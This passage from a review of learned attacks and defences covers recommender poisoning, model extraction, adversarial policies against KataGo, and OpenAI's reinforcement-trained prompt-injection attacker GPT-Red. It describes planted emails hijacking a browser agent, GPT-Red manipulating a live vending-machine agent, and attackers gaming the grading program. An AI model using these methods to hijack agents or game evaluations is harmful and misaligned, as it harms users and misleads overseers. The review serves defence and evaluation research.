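IndirectAD's lead over AIA is uncertain. In one test on randomly chosen target users, AIA scored zero and IndirectAD scored 0.40%. In another, with what appear to be the same settings, AIA scored 0.31% and IndirectAD scored 0.74%. When the second test used half as many fake accounts, AIA scored 0.15% and IndirectAD scored 0.19%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. *IndirectAD* includes no reinforcement learning attacks and none of the classic heuristics in its comparisons, on the grounds that such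 comparisons depend on each attack's assumptions.

The study also reports that FAP failed to detect its fake profiles, with an AUC of at most 0.22. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. At 0.22, FAP ranked the genuine user as more suspicious 78% of the time. A defender who noticed this could reverse the ranking and have a fairly good detector. A simpler detector, based on how often the items in a profile occur together, reached 0.72.

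*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a trigger. It attacks recommenders that generate the next item's code piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Every fake history ends with a popular trigger followed by the target, and the attacks differ only in the earlier items. The fake histories made up 1% of the data. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the target's hit ratio at 10 for users who had just chosen the trigger.

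| Items before the trigger | Industrial products | Office products | Short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 33.5 | 9.8 |
| Popular | 24.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Often chosen with the target | 24.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Optimized (DDSP) | 43.9 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| AlignPoison | 52.4 | 33.9 | 23.0 |

Random items did better than the optimized ones on two of the three datasets and were almost level on the third. This is a poor result for optimization, but the researchers adapted DDSP from a different task, and it has to convert its solution into the nearest real items. Without the trigger, random histories raised the hit ratio by at most 1.3 points. The fixed rule of putting the trigger next to the target therefore accounted for most of the increase in hit ratio on the two product datasets.

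AlignPoison chooses the earlier items by querying the victim, without using gradients or reinforcement learning. It searches for short histories of frequently recommended items after which the victim already ranks the trigger highly, and it assigns the most fake accounts to the best of these histories. In a test on the short videos with half as much fake data, 100 queries produced an increase of 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 for the full search.

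Some of these figures need checking, because the second and third rows for industrial products are identical at all five list lengths. On office products, doubling the fake data cut the effect of popular items from 11.5 points to 5.0. The large differences between attacks are probably real, but the small ones may not be.

### Copying the victim before attacking it

An attacker without the training data or parameters can still use gradients by making a copy of the victim model. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) uses the victim model to generate training data for the copy. The attacker enters a random item, picks one of the recommended items as the next input, and repeats. Because the recommender was trained to predict what people choose next, the resulting histories resemble those of real users.

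The attacker then trains a copy to reproduce the lists. He sees only the order of the items, not their scores, so training penalizes the copy if it scores any item above the one listed just before it, or scores a random unlisted item too highly. Once the copy is good enough, he can optimize an attack on it because he has its parameters. He then uses that attack on the victim by adding items to existing users' histories or by creating fake users.

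An attacker who copies the model makes all his queries before the attack, which avoids the main difficulty of learning from a retrained victim. If the operator retrains once a day, a policy like KGAttack's gets one reward a day, while the attacker copying the model can read thousands of lists from the same version. Copying does require a service that accepts made-up histories and returns long lists (100 items in this design). It also takes more queries than Yue and colleagues report, because they count each history as one query. The attacker reads a new list after every item, so a history of 50 items takes about 50 readings.

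In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) refine both stages. Their copy gives more weight to the top of each list. To add an item to a user's history, the attack computes a gradient on the copy, finds the real items closest to the gradient's direction, and favours those that people often choose along with the target. It tests the best candidates on the copy before choosing one.

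This is one of the few studies to test all three families of attack under one protocol. It compares a new attack with competitors including random items, a deep Q-learning policy and the earlier gradient-based attack of Yue and colleagues. The new attack did best on all three datasets, but the text gives only its margin over the strongest competitor, about 2.4% on MovieLens-1M, and doesn't name that competitor. The result therefore favours optimizing on a copy over reinforcement learning, but by an unknown amount.

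The test also suits the copying approach because the victim's parameters stay fixed, so the copy doesn't go out of date, and because the attacker adds items to real users' histories instead of creating accounts. Hongyue Zhang and colleagues say their attacker has no training data, yet the attack uses historical logs to determine which items go together.

The quality of the copy of the victim model seems to matter more than refining how items are chosen. Against BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, better copying raised the success rate from 0.817 to 0.837, while the new way of choosing items raised it only to 0.819. Good copies aren't always available. The best copies agreed with the victim on 63% to 76% of the top ten items on MovieLens-1M, but on only 36% to 47% on Amazon beauty products, which had much less data per item.

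When the victim does retrain, the only direct comparison is the fairness study by Wang and Ge. The learned policy outperformed the gradient-based attack there, but that attack was at a disadvantage because it was adapted from a promotion attack.

### Which family suits which kind of access

Attackers who know the victim's parameters have little reason to use reinforcement learning. White-box attacks outperformed learned attacks in the reprogramming tests, and a trained policy helped against online learners mainly when planning required too much computation.

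If the attacker has a good share of the training data but gets no feedback, gradient-based attacks on a surrogate have stronger evidence of beating heuristics than reinforcement learning does. The clearest evidence is AIA's results in *RecAD*. Policies trained on a simulator also beat heuristics under these conditions, and in the fairness study they even beat gradient-based attacks. But that is a single comparison with an adapted competitor, which is too little to show which approach is better, especially as LOKI's own reward depends on derivatives of its simulator.

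An attacker who has no data but can query a fixed recommender freely should probably copy it first. The copy turns a black-box problem into a white-box one, and the attacker can practise on it without further queries. The evidence for copying first is one study by researchers who were testing their own attack, but the argument from feedback also supports it.

The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when the attacker has no user data and can see only the recommendation lists shown to a few spy users. Such an attacker can't train a surrogate model or collect enough lists to copy the target model accurately. PoisonRec and KGAttack beat simple heuristics with this kind of feedback, though sometimes only slightly. Nobody has shown that gradient-based attacks fail under the same limits.

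An attacker with neither data nor feedback can use only heuristics. These are easy enough to try, and a well-chosen trigger can make them surprisingly strong. However, *RecAD*'s results on Yelp show that they can also push the target down, and an attacker without feedback would never find out.

These comparisons all concern recommenders and classifiers. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences and found that attacks adapted to each one got past most of them.

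## Defences tested against learned attackers

An attacker who can practise on a defended system can train its policy on that system's outputs, so the policy adapts to the defence as well as the model. An operator can respond by limiting the feedback the attacker learns from, limiting how much fake data can change the model, or adjusting the defence as the attack changes. Tests of recommender defences mostly use heuristic and gradient-based attacks, and the clearest tests against trained policies come from federated learning.

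### Limiting the attacker's feedback

An operator can slow the training of an attack by allowing fewer queries, returning less information or delaying the effect of new data. The image experiments provide some evidence on the first two. Huang and colleagues' attack saw only labels and still succeeded on about four in five images against the larger network, though it could use up to 20,000 queries on each. Hiding the scores therefore makes an attack need more queries but doesn't prevent it. A cap on queries would have to be very low, because Krone and colleagues' attack on one ImageNet classifier needed a median of only 79. A cap of 79 per image would still have let about half of the attacks through.

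*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) examines active defences, which control how a classifier responds to queries. It concludes that these defences are necessary against label-only attacks but insufficient if the attacker adapts to them. Adaptive attacks consistently did better than non-adaptive ones, especially against active defences.

Researchers studying recommenders have mostly assumed limits on feedback without measuring their effect. Slower feedback would do little to LOKI, which Zhang and colleagues train on a simulator, but it would delay attacks like KGAttack. The size of the delay is unknown because none of these studies runs the same attack with feedback at different speeds. A shop also can't hide its recommendations from spy users without hiding them from customers.

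The evidence for making accounts scarce is better. LOKI's display rate rose as each fake account went from 5 actions to 15, so a limit on new accounts' activity would have weakened the attack. In the federated learning experiments, the attack did serious damage with eight malicious devices out of 100, but not with seven. These experiments set the number of accounts or devices directly, so they don't measure how far a particular check, such as phone verification, would reduce it.

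Researchers also disagree about how scarce accounts already are. Zhang and colleagues write that attackers can easily buy them, while Zongwei Wang and colleagues call the usual budget of 1% of users a considerable expense. Both may be right, since 1% is about 220 accounts in LOKI's dataset but a million on a platform with 100 million users.

### Detecting fake profiles

Zhang and colleagues describe LOKI's fake profiles as "unnoticeable" to platform operators. Their evidence is a chart of how many items each user chose, which looks similar before and after the attack. But the chart would look similar almost regardless of what the fake accounts did. They equalled 3% of users, so adding them could change the share of accounts with any given number of items by at most about three percentage points. Each fake account chose 15 items, more than twice the genuine users' average of 6.5.

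Detectors also examine more than length. The survey by Zongwei Wang and colleagues describes detectors that use the popularity of the chosen items, the timing of ratings, the similarity between users, and mismatches between a review's text and its star rating. Some link users who rated the same items and search the resulting network for suspicious groups. LOKI used about 670 accounts to promote the same 20 items, in a dataset where the average item had only 12 interactions, so this kind of detector might well find these accounts. Zhang and colleagues ran no detector and left defences to future work, so their claim is untested.

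The best available evidence comes from attacks that were not trained by reinforcement learning. In *RecAD*, Changsheng Wang and colleagues tested six detectors on heuristic attacks and on attacks that use neural networks or a surrogate model. The three detectors that learned from labelled fake users caught between 63% and 91% of the fakes. Of the three that worked without a full set of labels, one caught none, another caught at most 6%, and FAP caught between 18% and 97%, depending on the attack.

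Three of these six detectors also appear in *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021), which found profiles generated by neural networks harder to detect than hand-designed ones. Small attacks were hard to detect whatever their design. When fake users made up 1% of all users, one detector missed them on one dataset, and another detector missed nearly all of them on a second dataset. Similarly, *IndirectAD* found that a detector based on item co-occurrence did worse against five fake accounts than against ten.

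Labelled examples make detection more consistent, but Cheng and colleagues point out that real services seldom have them. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than *RecAD*'s figures suggest. Its best supervised detector caught 91% of the fake users from AIA, the surrogate-based attack, and wrongly flagged 5.4% of genuine users. Its precision was also about 91%, which is possible only if nearly 40% of the users in the test were fake. If only 100 of a shop's 10,000 users were fake, a detector with the same error rates would flag 91 fake users and about 535 genuine ones.

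The performance of these detectors against a trained policy probably depends on the policy's reward. LOKI's reward did not account for concealment, while Su and colleagues trained their profile pollution attack with a penalty for unusual histories.

### Training recommenders to resist fake data

An operator who is unsure which users are fake can reduce the influence of suspected users instead of removing them. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this for recommenders that predict a user's next choice. It trains a classifier alongside the recommender to estimate how likely each user is to be fake. The classifier learns from sample bandwagon profiles and from a language model's assessment of each user's history.

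Each user has a running total of points that determines how much their history counts in training. At intervals during training, every user whose estimate is above the average loses one point, and the program divides those points equally among the others. If 20 of 100 users are above the average, each loses one point and the other 80 gain a quarter of a point. At that rate, a genuine user whom the classifier wrongly suspects once can recover after four rounds below the average.

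The table shows the percentage of users who had a target item in their top 50 recommendations on Amazon games data, with fake accounts equal to 1% of users. DP and Rev are optimized attacks. GraphRfi detects fake users during training, and APR is a form of adversarial training, which exposes the model to harmful disturbances so it learns to withstand them.

| Attack | No defence | GraphRfi | APR | LoRec |
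|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Bandwagon | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| DP | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Rev | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

LoRec reduced the effect of every attack by 78% to 92%. It left the quality of ordinary recommendations almost unchanged on a news dataset, while APR lowered their hit ratio from 11.3% to 10.3%. GraphRfi gave no measurable protection against the optimized attacks, although it was trained on examples of fake users. It relies on fake users behaving unpredictably, but the DP attack builds their profiles from a model's predictions.

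APR prepares the recommender for an attacker who wants to make all recommendations worse, but an attacker promoting one product does not need to do that. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) adds that most attacks affect only a minority of users, so protecting every user against the worst attack may degrade the service for the rest.

LoRec's results are strong, but all four attacks were designed before it existed. None used reinforcement learning or adapted to the defence. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that defences tested only on existing attacks lead to an endless "cat-and-mouse game", and offers a proof instead. PORE trains many recommenders, each on a small random sample of users, and recommends the items they suggest most often. If 10 of 10,000 accounts are fake, a sample of 200 users has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

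For a given number of fake accounts, PORE can calculate how many of a user's original recommendations are certain to remain. The guarantee holds for any ratings the fake accounts enter, so it covers trained policies without needing to be tested against them. It weakens as the number of fake accounts grows. With 100 in the same example, only 13% of samples would be clean. The guarantee also does little to rule out promotion, because even if eight of ten recommendations are certain to remain, an attacker could still get a product into one of the other two places.

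### A server that learns how to combine updates

Li, Sun and Zheng's learned attack on federated learning did well against servers that always combined updates in the same way. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) gives the server its own learned policy for combining updates. The defence, AdaAggRL, relies on honest devices training on the same data throughout, so the data inferred from their updates should be similar in every round.

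The server can't see that data, but it can search for images that would have produced a similar update. It then calculates four measures for each device:

- how closely the reconstructed images match those from the device's earlier rounds
- how closely they match the average across all participating devices
- how closely the device's earlier images match that average
- how well the reconstructed images reproduce the actual update, which indicates how far to trust the other measures.

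In each round, the policy chooses how much weight to give each measure and where to set a cutoff. The server ignores devices that score below the cutoff and weights the others by their scores, with a penalty for devices it has recently excluded. The policy's reward is the fall in the global model's loss, which is the attackers' reward with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues train the policy with TD3, the actor-critic method that Margiotta and colleagues used for an attack.

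In the main tests, 20 of 100 devices were malicious. The table shows the global model's accuracy after 500 rounds.

| Images | Learned attack: best of five other defences | Learned attack: AdaAggRL | Three hand-designed attacks: AdaAggRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spread evenly over devices | 73.0% | 96.6% | 96.4–96.6% |
| Digits, spread unevenly | 49.0% | 95.6% | 96.0–96.2% |
| Clothing | 63.0% | 83.4% | 84.0–84.1% |
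| Letters and digits | 24.0% | 87.9% | 87.8–88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.5% | 75.3% | 74.5–75.8% |

Against AdaAggRL, the learned attack did hardly any more damage than the hand-designed ones. The figures for the other defences are less precise than they look. Of the 25 accuracies under the learned attack, 24 are multiples of 1/32 or 1/200, which suggests they come from very small sets of test images. With 200 images, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The smallest gap in the table, 11 points on CIFAR-10, is about three times that, so AdaAggRL's advantage is probably real.

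The defence made each round 21% slower on digits and 50% slower on CIFAR-10 than the average of the other methods. Federated learning is also supposed to keep data on people's devices, but this defence has the server reconstruct an approximation of that data. Wang and colleagues limit the reconstruction to 30 steps and say they don't need precise images.

A more serious question is whether the attackers trained against AdaAggRL, which the main text does not specify. The learned attack trains on a simulator that includes the server's method of combining updates, and Wang and colleagues assume that the attackers know a great deal about the server. They leave new attacks on adaptive defences to future work.

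### Why the attacker has to be retrained

Testing against one fixed attack can favour a defence that does worse against an attacker who learns. In an invented example, a server can defend its model with rule A or rule B, and an attacker has two possible attacks. Under rule A, the model is 95% accurate against the first attack and 40% accurate against the second. Under rule B, the figures are 85% and 80%. Rule A looks better if researchers test only the first attack. But an attacker who trains against whichever rule is in use will settle on the second attack, against which rule B is better by 40 percentage points.

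A test with a fixed attack gives only an upper limit on the accuracy a defence can guarantee, because the best attack on that defence does at least as much damage and possibly far more.

*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds the attacker's response into the training of the defence. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. The server is the leader, and the method searches for the defence that performs best after the attacker has replied. The type of attack isn't known in advance, so the server assigns a probability to each type.

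The defence is a policy that adjusts existing safeguards, such as the maximum size of an update. Before the real training begins, the server simulates federated learning with artificially generated data and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw several types of attack from a pool.
2. Adjust the defence to each one separately.
3. Train each attacker against the adjusted defence until it stops improving.
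4. Adjust each defence again, this time to the retrained attacker.
5. Move the shared starting policy towards the average of the adjusted defences.

During real training, the server keeps adjusting the policy to the attack it encounters. The simulation requires an upper limit on the share of malicious devices and a rough estimate of how much the data varies between devices.

Under attacks trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy quickly rose to about 90% on digits and 70% on CIFAR-10, and stayed there. A version of the defence trained only against fixed attacks recovered much more slowly. Li and colleagues also trained an attacker against each defence before the run began, a test the AAAI study did not run. The attacker trained against the Krum rule easily defeated it, but the one trained against the Stackelberg defence had almost no effect. This test may have favoured the defender, though,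 because the attacker had trained against the defence's starting policy and the defence could adjust further during the run.

The Stackelberg defence, which prepares for the worst attacker, is evidently limited by the pool of attacks in its simulation. Against a hand-designed attack of a type not used in its training, it was up to five points less accurate than the version trained on fixed attacks. It was also weak against unfamiliar backdoors, attacks that teach a model to mislabel any image containing a certain pattern, called the trigger. When the server didn't have the trigger, the backdoor still worked about half the time at the end of training.

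Some of the language model studies, including *PISmith* and *The Attacker Moves Second*, also adapted the attacker to the defended system. OpenAI has trained models during development against its own automated attacker of this kind, GPT-Red. By contrast, the tests of LoRec and of *RecAD*'s detectors did not retrain an attacker by reinforcement learning.

Retraining the attacker makes a test much harder to pass, but a defence can still pass because the attacker was poorly trained. In Yin and colleagues' curriculum experiments, GPT-5.6-Luna withstood an attacker trained directly against it but not one trained first on models that were easier to attack.

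## Evidence from systems in use

Researchers set up most of the recommenders, federated networks and image classifiers in these experiments themselves, so a successful attack on one does not show that the method would work on a system with real users. Some studies report attacks on "deployed" models, but that word covers three quite different kinds of test.

- Researchers may test a released model in a laboratory. It is the same model that customers use, but the researchers run their own copy or pay for access, and no operator tries to stop them. Yin and colleagues' curriculum experiments on GPT-5.6 are an example.
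- A company may test its own product. The attacker then faces a whole system, including its tools and safeguards, but often gets information that an outsider would not have.
- Someone may attack a live service from outside. They see only what the service shows its users, failed attempts leave traces, and the operator can change the system or block them at any time.

Trained policies have succeeded in laboratories and in companies' own tests. There is much less evidence from live services.

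### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-documented case began in a laboratory and ended on a public server. KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained policies whose only purpose was to beat it. (This is Tony Wang, who is not among the Wangs of the recommender studies.)

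If the opponent's program stays fixed, a game of Go is a Markov decision process for the attacker. The state is the board position, the action is the next move, and the reward depends on who wins. The reward is delayed because a game often lasts 200 moves or more. It is also sparse at first, because an untrained network almost always loses to KataGo.

The researchers trained each adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. They also had it predict other features of the game, such as which player would own each point of the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

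"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" assumes gray-box access, meaning that the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its parameters or compute its gradients. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Such access is realistic for a program that anyone can download. A closed service would not offer unlimited predictions or the archive of earlier versions that the adversary's training curriculum relied on.

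The first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, meaning that KataGo did not examine possible continuations before each move. When searching 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the original KataGo still lost 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer,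 it lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness, but it is otherwise a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before it loses the ring of stones. Training the adversary to find this weakness took a lot of computation, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

Tony Wang and colleagues also put the adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. Other people's programs lost to it in ordinary games, while human novices beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it by hand. They won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a customized KataGo run by someone else. They won again after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would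 let a human professional beat practically any opponent.

In the games against the customized KataGo, a person attacked a live system from outside, using a weakness the trained policy had found earlier on a public copy of a similar program. The policy itself transferred poorly to programs with other networks, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though people using the same strategy have beaten both. The policy still chose moves as if its opponents would reply like KataGo, whereas a human player could adjust.

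### Repairs that stopped only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After more training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

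Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one of the others, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a new program using a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant points on the board. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this was why it misjudged large rings.

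The table shows how often ring-attack adversaries won after training against each repaired program.

| Repair | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo had at least one weakness besides the ring. Another adversary got the December 2023 network to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

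The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary without exposing it to any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games with 512 positions searched per move but only 4% with 4,096. The adversary that had trained through all nine rounds did far better with search, which fits the finding on language models that an attacker benefits from training on easier victims. But it had also used at least five times as much computation, so that training may not fully explain the difference.

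The adversary from the nine rounds used 26% as much computation as its victim if KataGo's original training is counted. Within the nine rounds alone, however, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the repairs. Someone who already has a strong program can therefore patch each known attack with relatively little computation, but the patch doesn't prevent the next attack.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The old adversary's success rate was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the combined one. All the games began from positions in which a ring had already formed, and the researchers did not train a new adversary. The result shows that the combined network recognizes rings better, but not that it would withstand an adversary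 trained against it.

KataGo moved to transformers in 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The attacks described here were on KataGo's older networks, so they do not show whether the new ones have the same weakness.

### A trained attacker for a browser agent

Makers of language-model agents have begun to train attackers against their own products. The agent in OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, can read pages and emails, click and type on the user's behalf. Any page or message it reads might contain a prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write such injections. The attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the agent and returns its full reasoning and actions. The attacker can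 then revise and retest the draft several times before submitting a final version.

OpenAI writes that it chose reinforcement learning partly because the attacker's successes are sparse and delayed. A harmful task such as a bank transfer takes an agent many steps, and the attacker succeeds only if the agent completes it. This reason is puzzling by itself, since sparse and delayed rewards make reinforcement learning slow. The simulator probably matters more, because it gives the attacker a detailed record of each failure instead of only reporting that the attack failed.

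The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, using strategies that OpenAI had not seen from its human testers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent on the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users.

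OpenAI's trained attacker found real flaws in a product. However, OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so its account does not show how often the attacks worked or how well the update fixed the flaws. OpenAI also acknowledges that its attacker had an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI published a much fuller account of a later attacker in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the language model GPT-5.5 and trained it mainly to write prompt injections, with some training on jailbreaks. The training took about as much computation as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models.

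GPT-Red trained at the same time as a group of defenders, which are the victims in this report's terms. Each round of training had the following steps:

1. The program picks a task and a defender. The task might be to search the web or edit some code.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final attack. The trial runs themselves don't count.
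4. The program checks whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero reward.
5. The defender carries on with its task and encounters the attack.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was meant to make it do. The defender earns one if it resists and completes the original task. Both models are then updated.

GPT-Red's final attack is a single decision, as in other prompt injections, but the search for it is sequential because GPT-Red receives the defender's response to each draft before writing the next. In a separate test with an untrained attacker, revising drafts this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

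Training the attacker and defenders together also helps when attacks rarely succeed. The defenders start out easier to beat and improve gradually, which gives the attacker a curriculum that no one has to design. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker with only one defender tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. With nine different defenders, an early version of the attacker learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and an attack that beat one defender often failed on the others.

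Invalid attacks earn zero reward to prevent cheating. A real outsider might control one web page but not the browser's search tool, so GPT-Red may change only one tool result or a few unprotected files. A mixture of ordinary code and language models checks each attack against these limits. Some attackers still exploited the scoring, for example by writing messages that caused the grading program to count a harmless reply as a violation.

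Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access as black-box because it cannot read the defender's parameters, but it still gets far more information than most outsiders would. It usually knows the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the token likelihoods, or how probable each word of the output was. Like a classifier's confidence scores, these likelihoods can show whether a failed attack came closer to working.

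In most of these tests, the defender was also certain to encounter the attack. An outsider who plants text on a web page can't be sure that anyone's agent will read it, and may never find out what happened.

### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers. GPT-Red had trained on different scenarios and goals.

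Not all of this lead comes from training. GPT-5.5, GPT-Red's starting model, roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without any queries. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. It is unclear whether the two percentages measure the same thing, because they are described as shares of scenarios in the post and as an average success rate in the paper. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find new types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

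Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, given the same tools, gives a better idea of what the training added. Both tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, with three runs each. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working vending machine in its office. The machine, built by the company Andon Labs, has an AI agent that talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals:

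- It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.
- It had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents.
- It cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI disclosed the flaws and reported that tests of new safeguards were under way.

This is the closest any of OpenAI's experiments came to an attack on a live service. As in LOKI, the attacker prepared on a simulator and then attacked the real victim, but GPT-Red's simulator closely copied the real system and showed what the agent did in response to each draft. An outsider would have to build such a copy first. OpenAI does not report how many attempts GPT-Red made on the real machine, and success against one machine is little evidence of how often it would succeed against others.

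### How much more robust GPT-5.6 became

The purpose of GPT-Red was to make OpenAI's own models harder to attack. After training it, OpenAI used its attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on which attacks the model then faced:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the operator's instructions.
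- An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a new class of direct injections. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of these, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.
- In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and write new attacks for it. Fewer than 4% succeeded.
- GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks in the contest's dataset, after a correction for one grading error.
- OpenAI had kept the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, along with some whole types of task, out of GPT-5.6's training. On these tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

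The 0.05% figure is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had already been trained against that attacker's methods. The last result is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, and it is much less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors keep some scores below 100%, so the true rates may be somewhat better.

None of these tests used an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could query GPT-5.6 and adapt its drafts, which makes the test harder than replaying old attacks. But the Go experiments, and Yin and colleagues' curriculum experiments on two other versions of GPT-5.6, show how much an attacker can gain from further training.

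It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI does not report results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI had also trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the post.

In a smaller but more direct test, Wallace and colleagues trained a small model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed language model that could query the small model, and an attacker that trained alongside it. The small model improved fastest and became most robust when trained against the third. OpenAI also reports that adversarial training made GPT-5.6 safer without reducing its ordinary abilities or making it refuse more legitimate requests.

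OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, which keeps a powerful attack tool away from criminals but also prevents outside researchers from repeating these tests. It has not relied on the training alone for protection. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. It planned to continue automated red teaming after the release.

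### Live recommenders

Researchers have manipulated recommendations on real websites, but without training a policy. Many sites recommend items that visitors tend to view together. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, exploited this by faking visits that linked a target item to other items, called anchors. To reach the most users with a limited number of fake visits, they chose the anchors and the number of visits for each by solving a linear optimization problem.

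Yang and colleagues report that the recommenders of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn were all vulnerable. On YouTube, they promoted 20 target videos within three weeks, using one computer of moderate power.

Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that in 2017 outsiders could use fake activity to change recommendations on major sites, but it is weak evidence about learned attacks on today's services. They knew roughly how the sites turned shared visits into recommendations, so they could calculate a good attack directly and did not need to learn one from rewards. Large sites have also had years to change their recommenders and their checks for fake activity.

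There appears to be no public case of a trained policy poisoning a live recommender. PoisonRec, CopyAttack, KGAttack, LOKI and DRLAttack all ran on stored data. *IndirectAD*, a non-learning attack described as "practical" in its paper's title, also ran on stored data, from public Amazon, Steam and MovieLens datasets.

Attempts may have gone unreported. A successful attacker would have little reason to publish, and a shop might not notice an attack or might prefer not to disclose it. Researchers also have good reason to avoid an experiment that would distort what real customers see and could harm competing sellers.

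But slow feedback would seriously hinder anyone who did try. If a fake profile took three weeks to show its full effect, as the YouTube promotion may have done, the 25 readings in one KGAttack run would take almost a year and a half.
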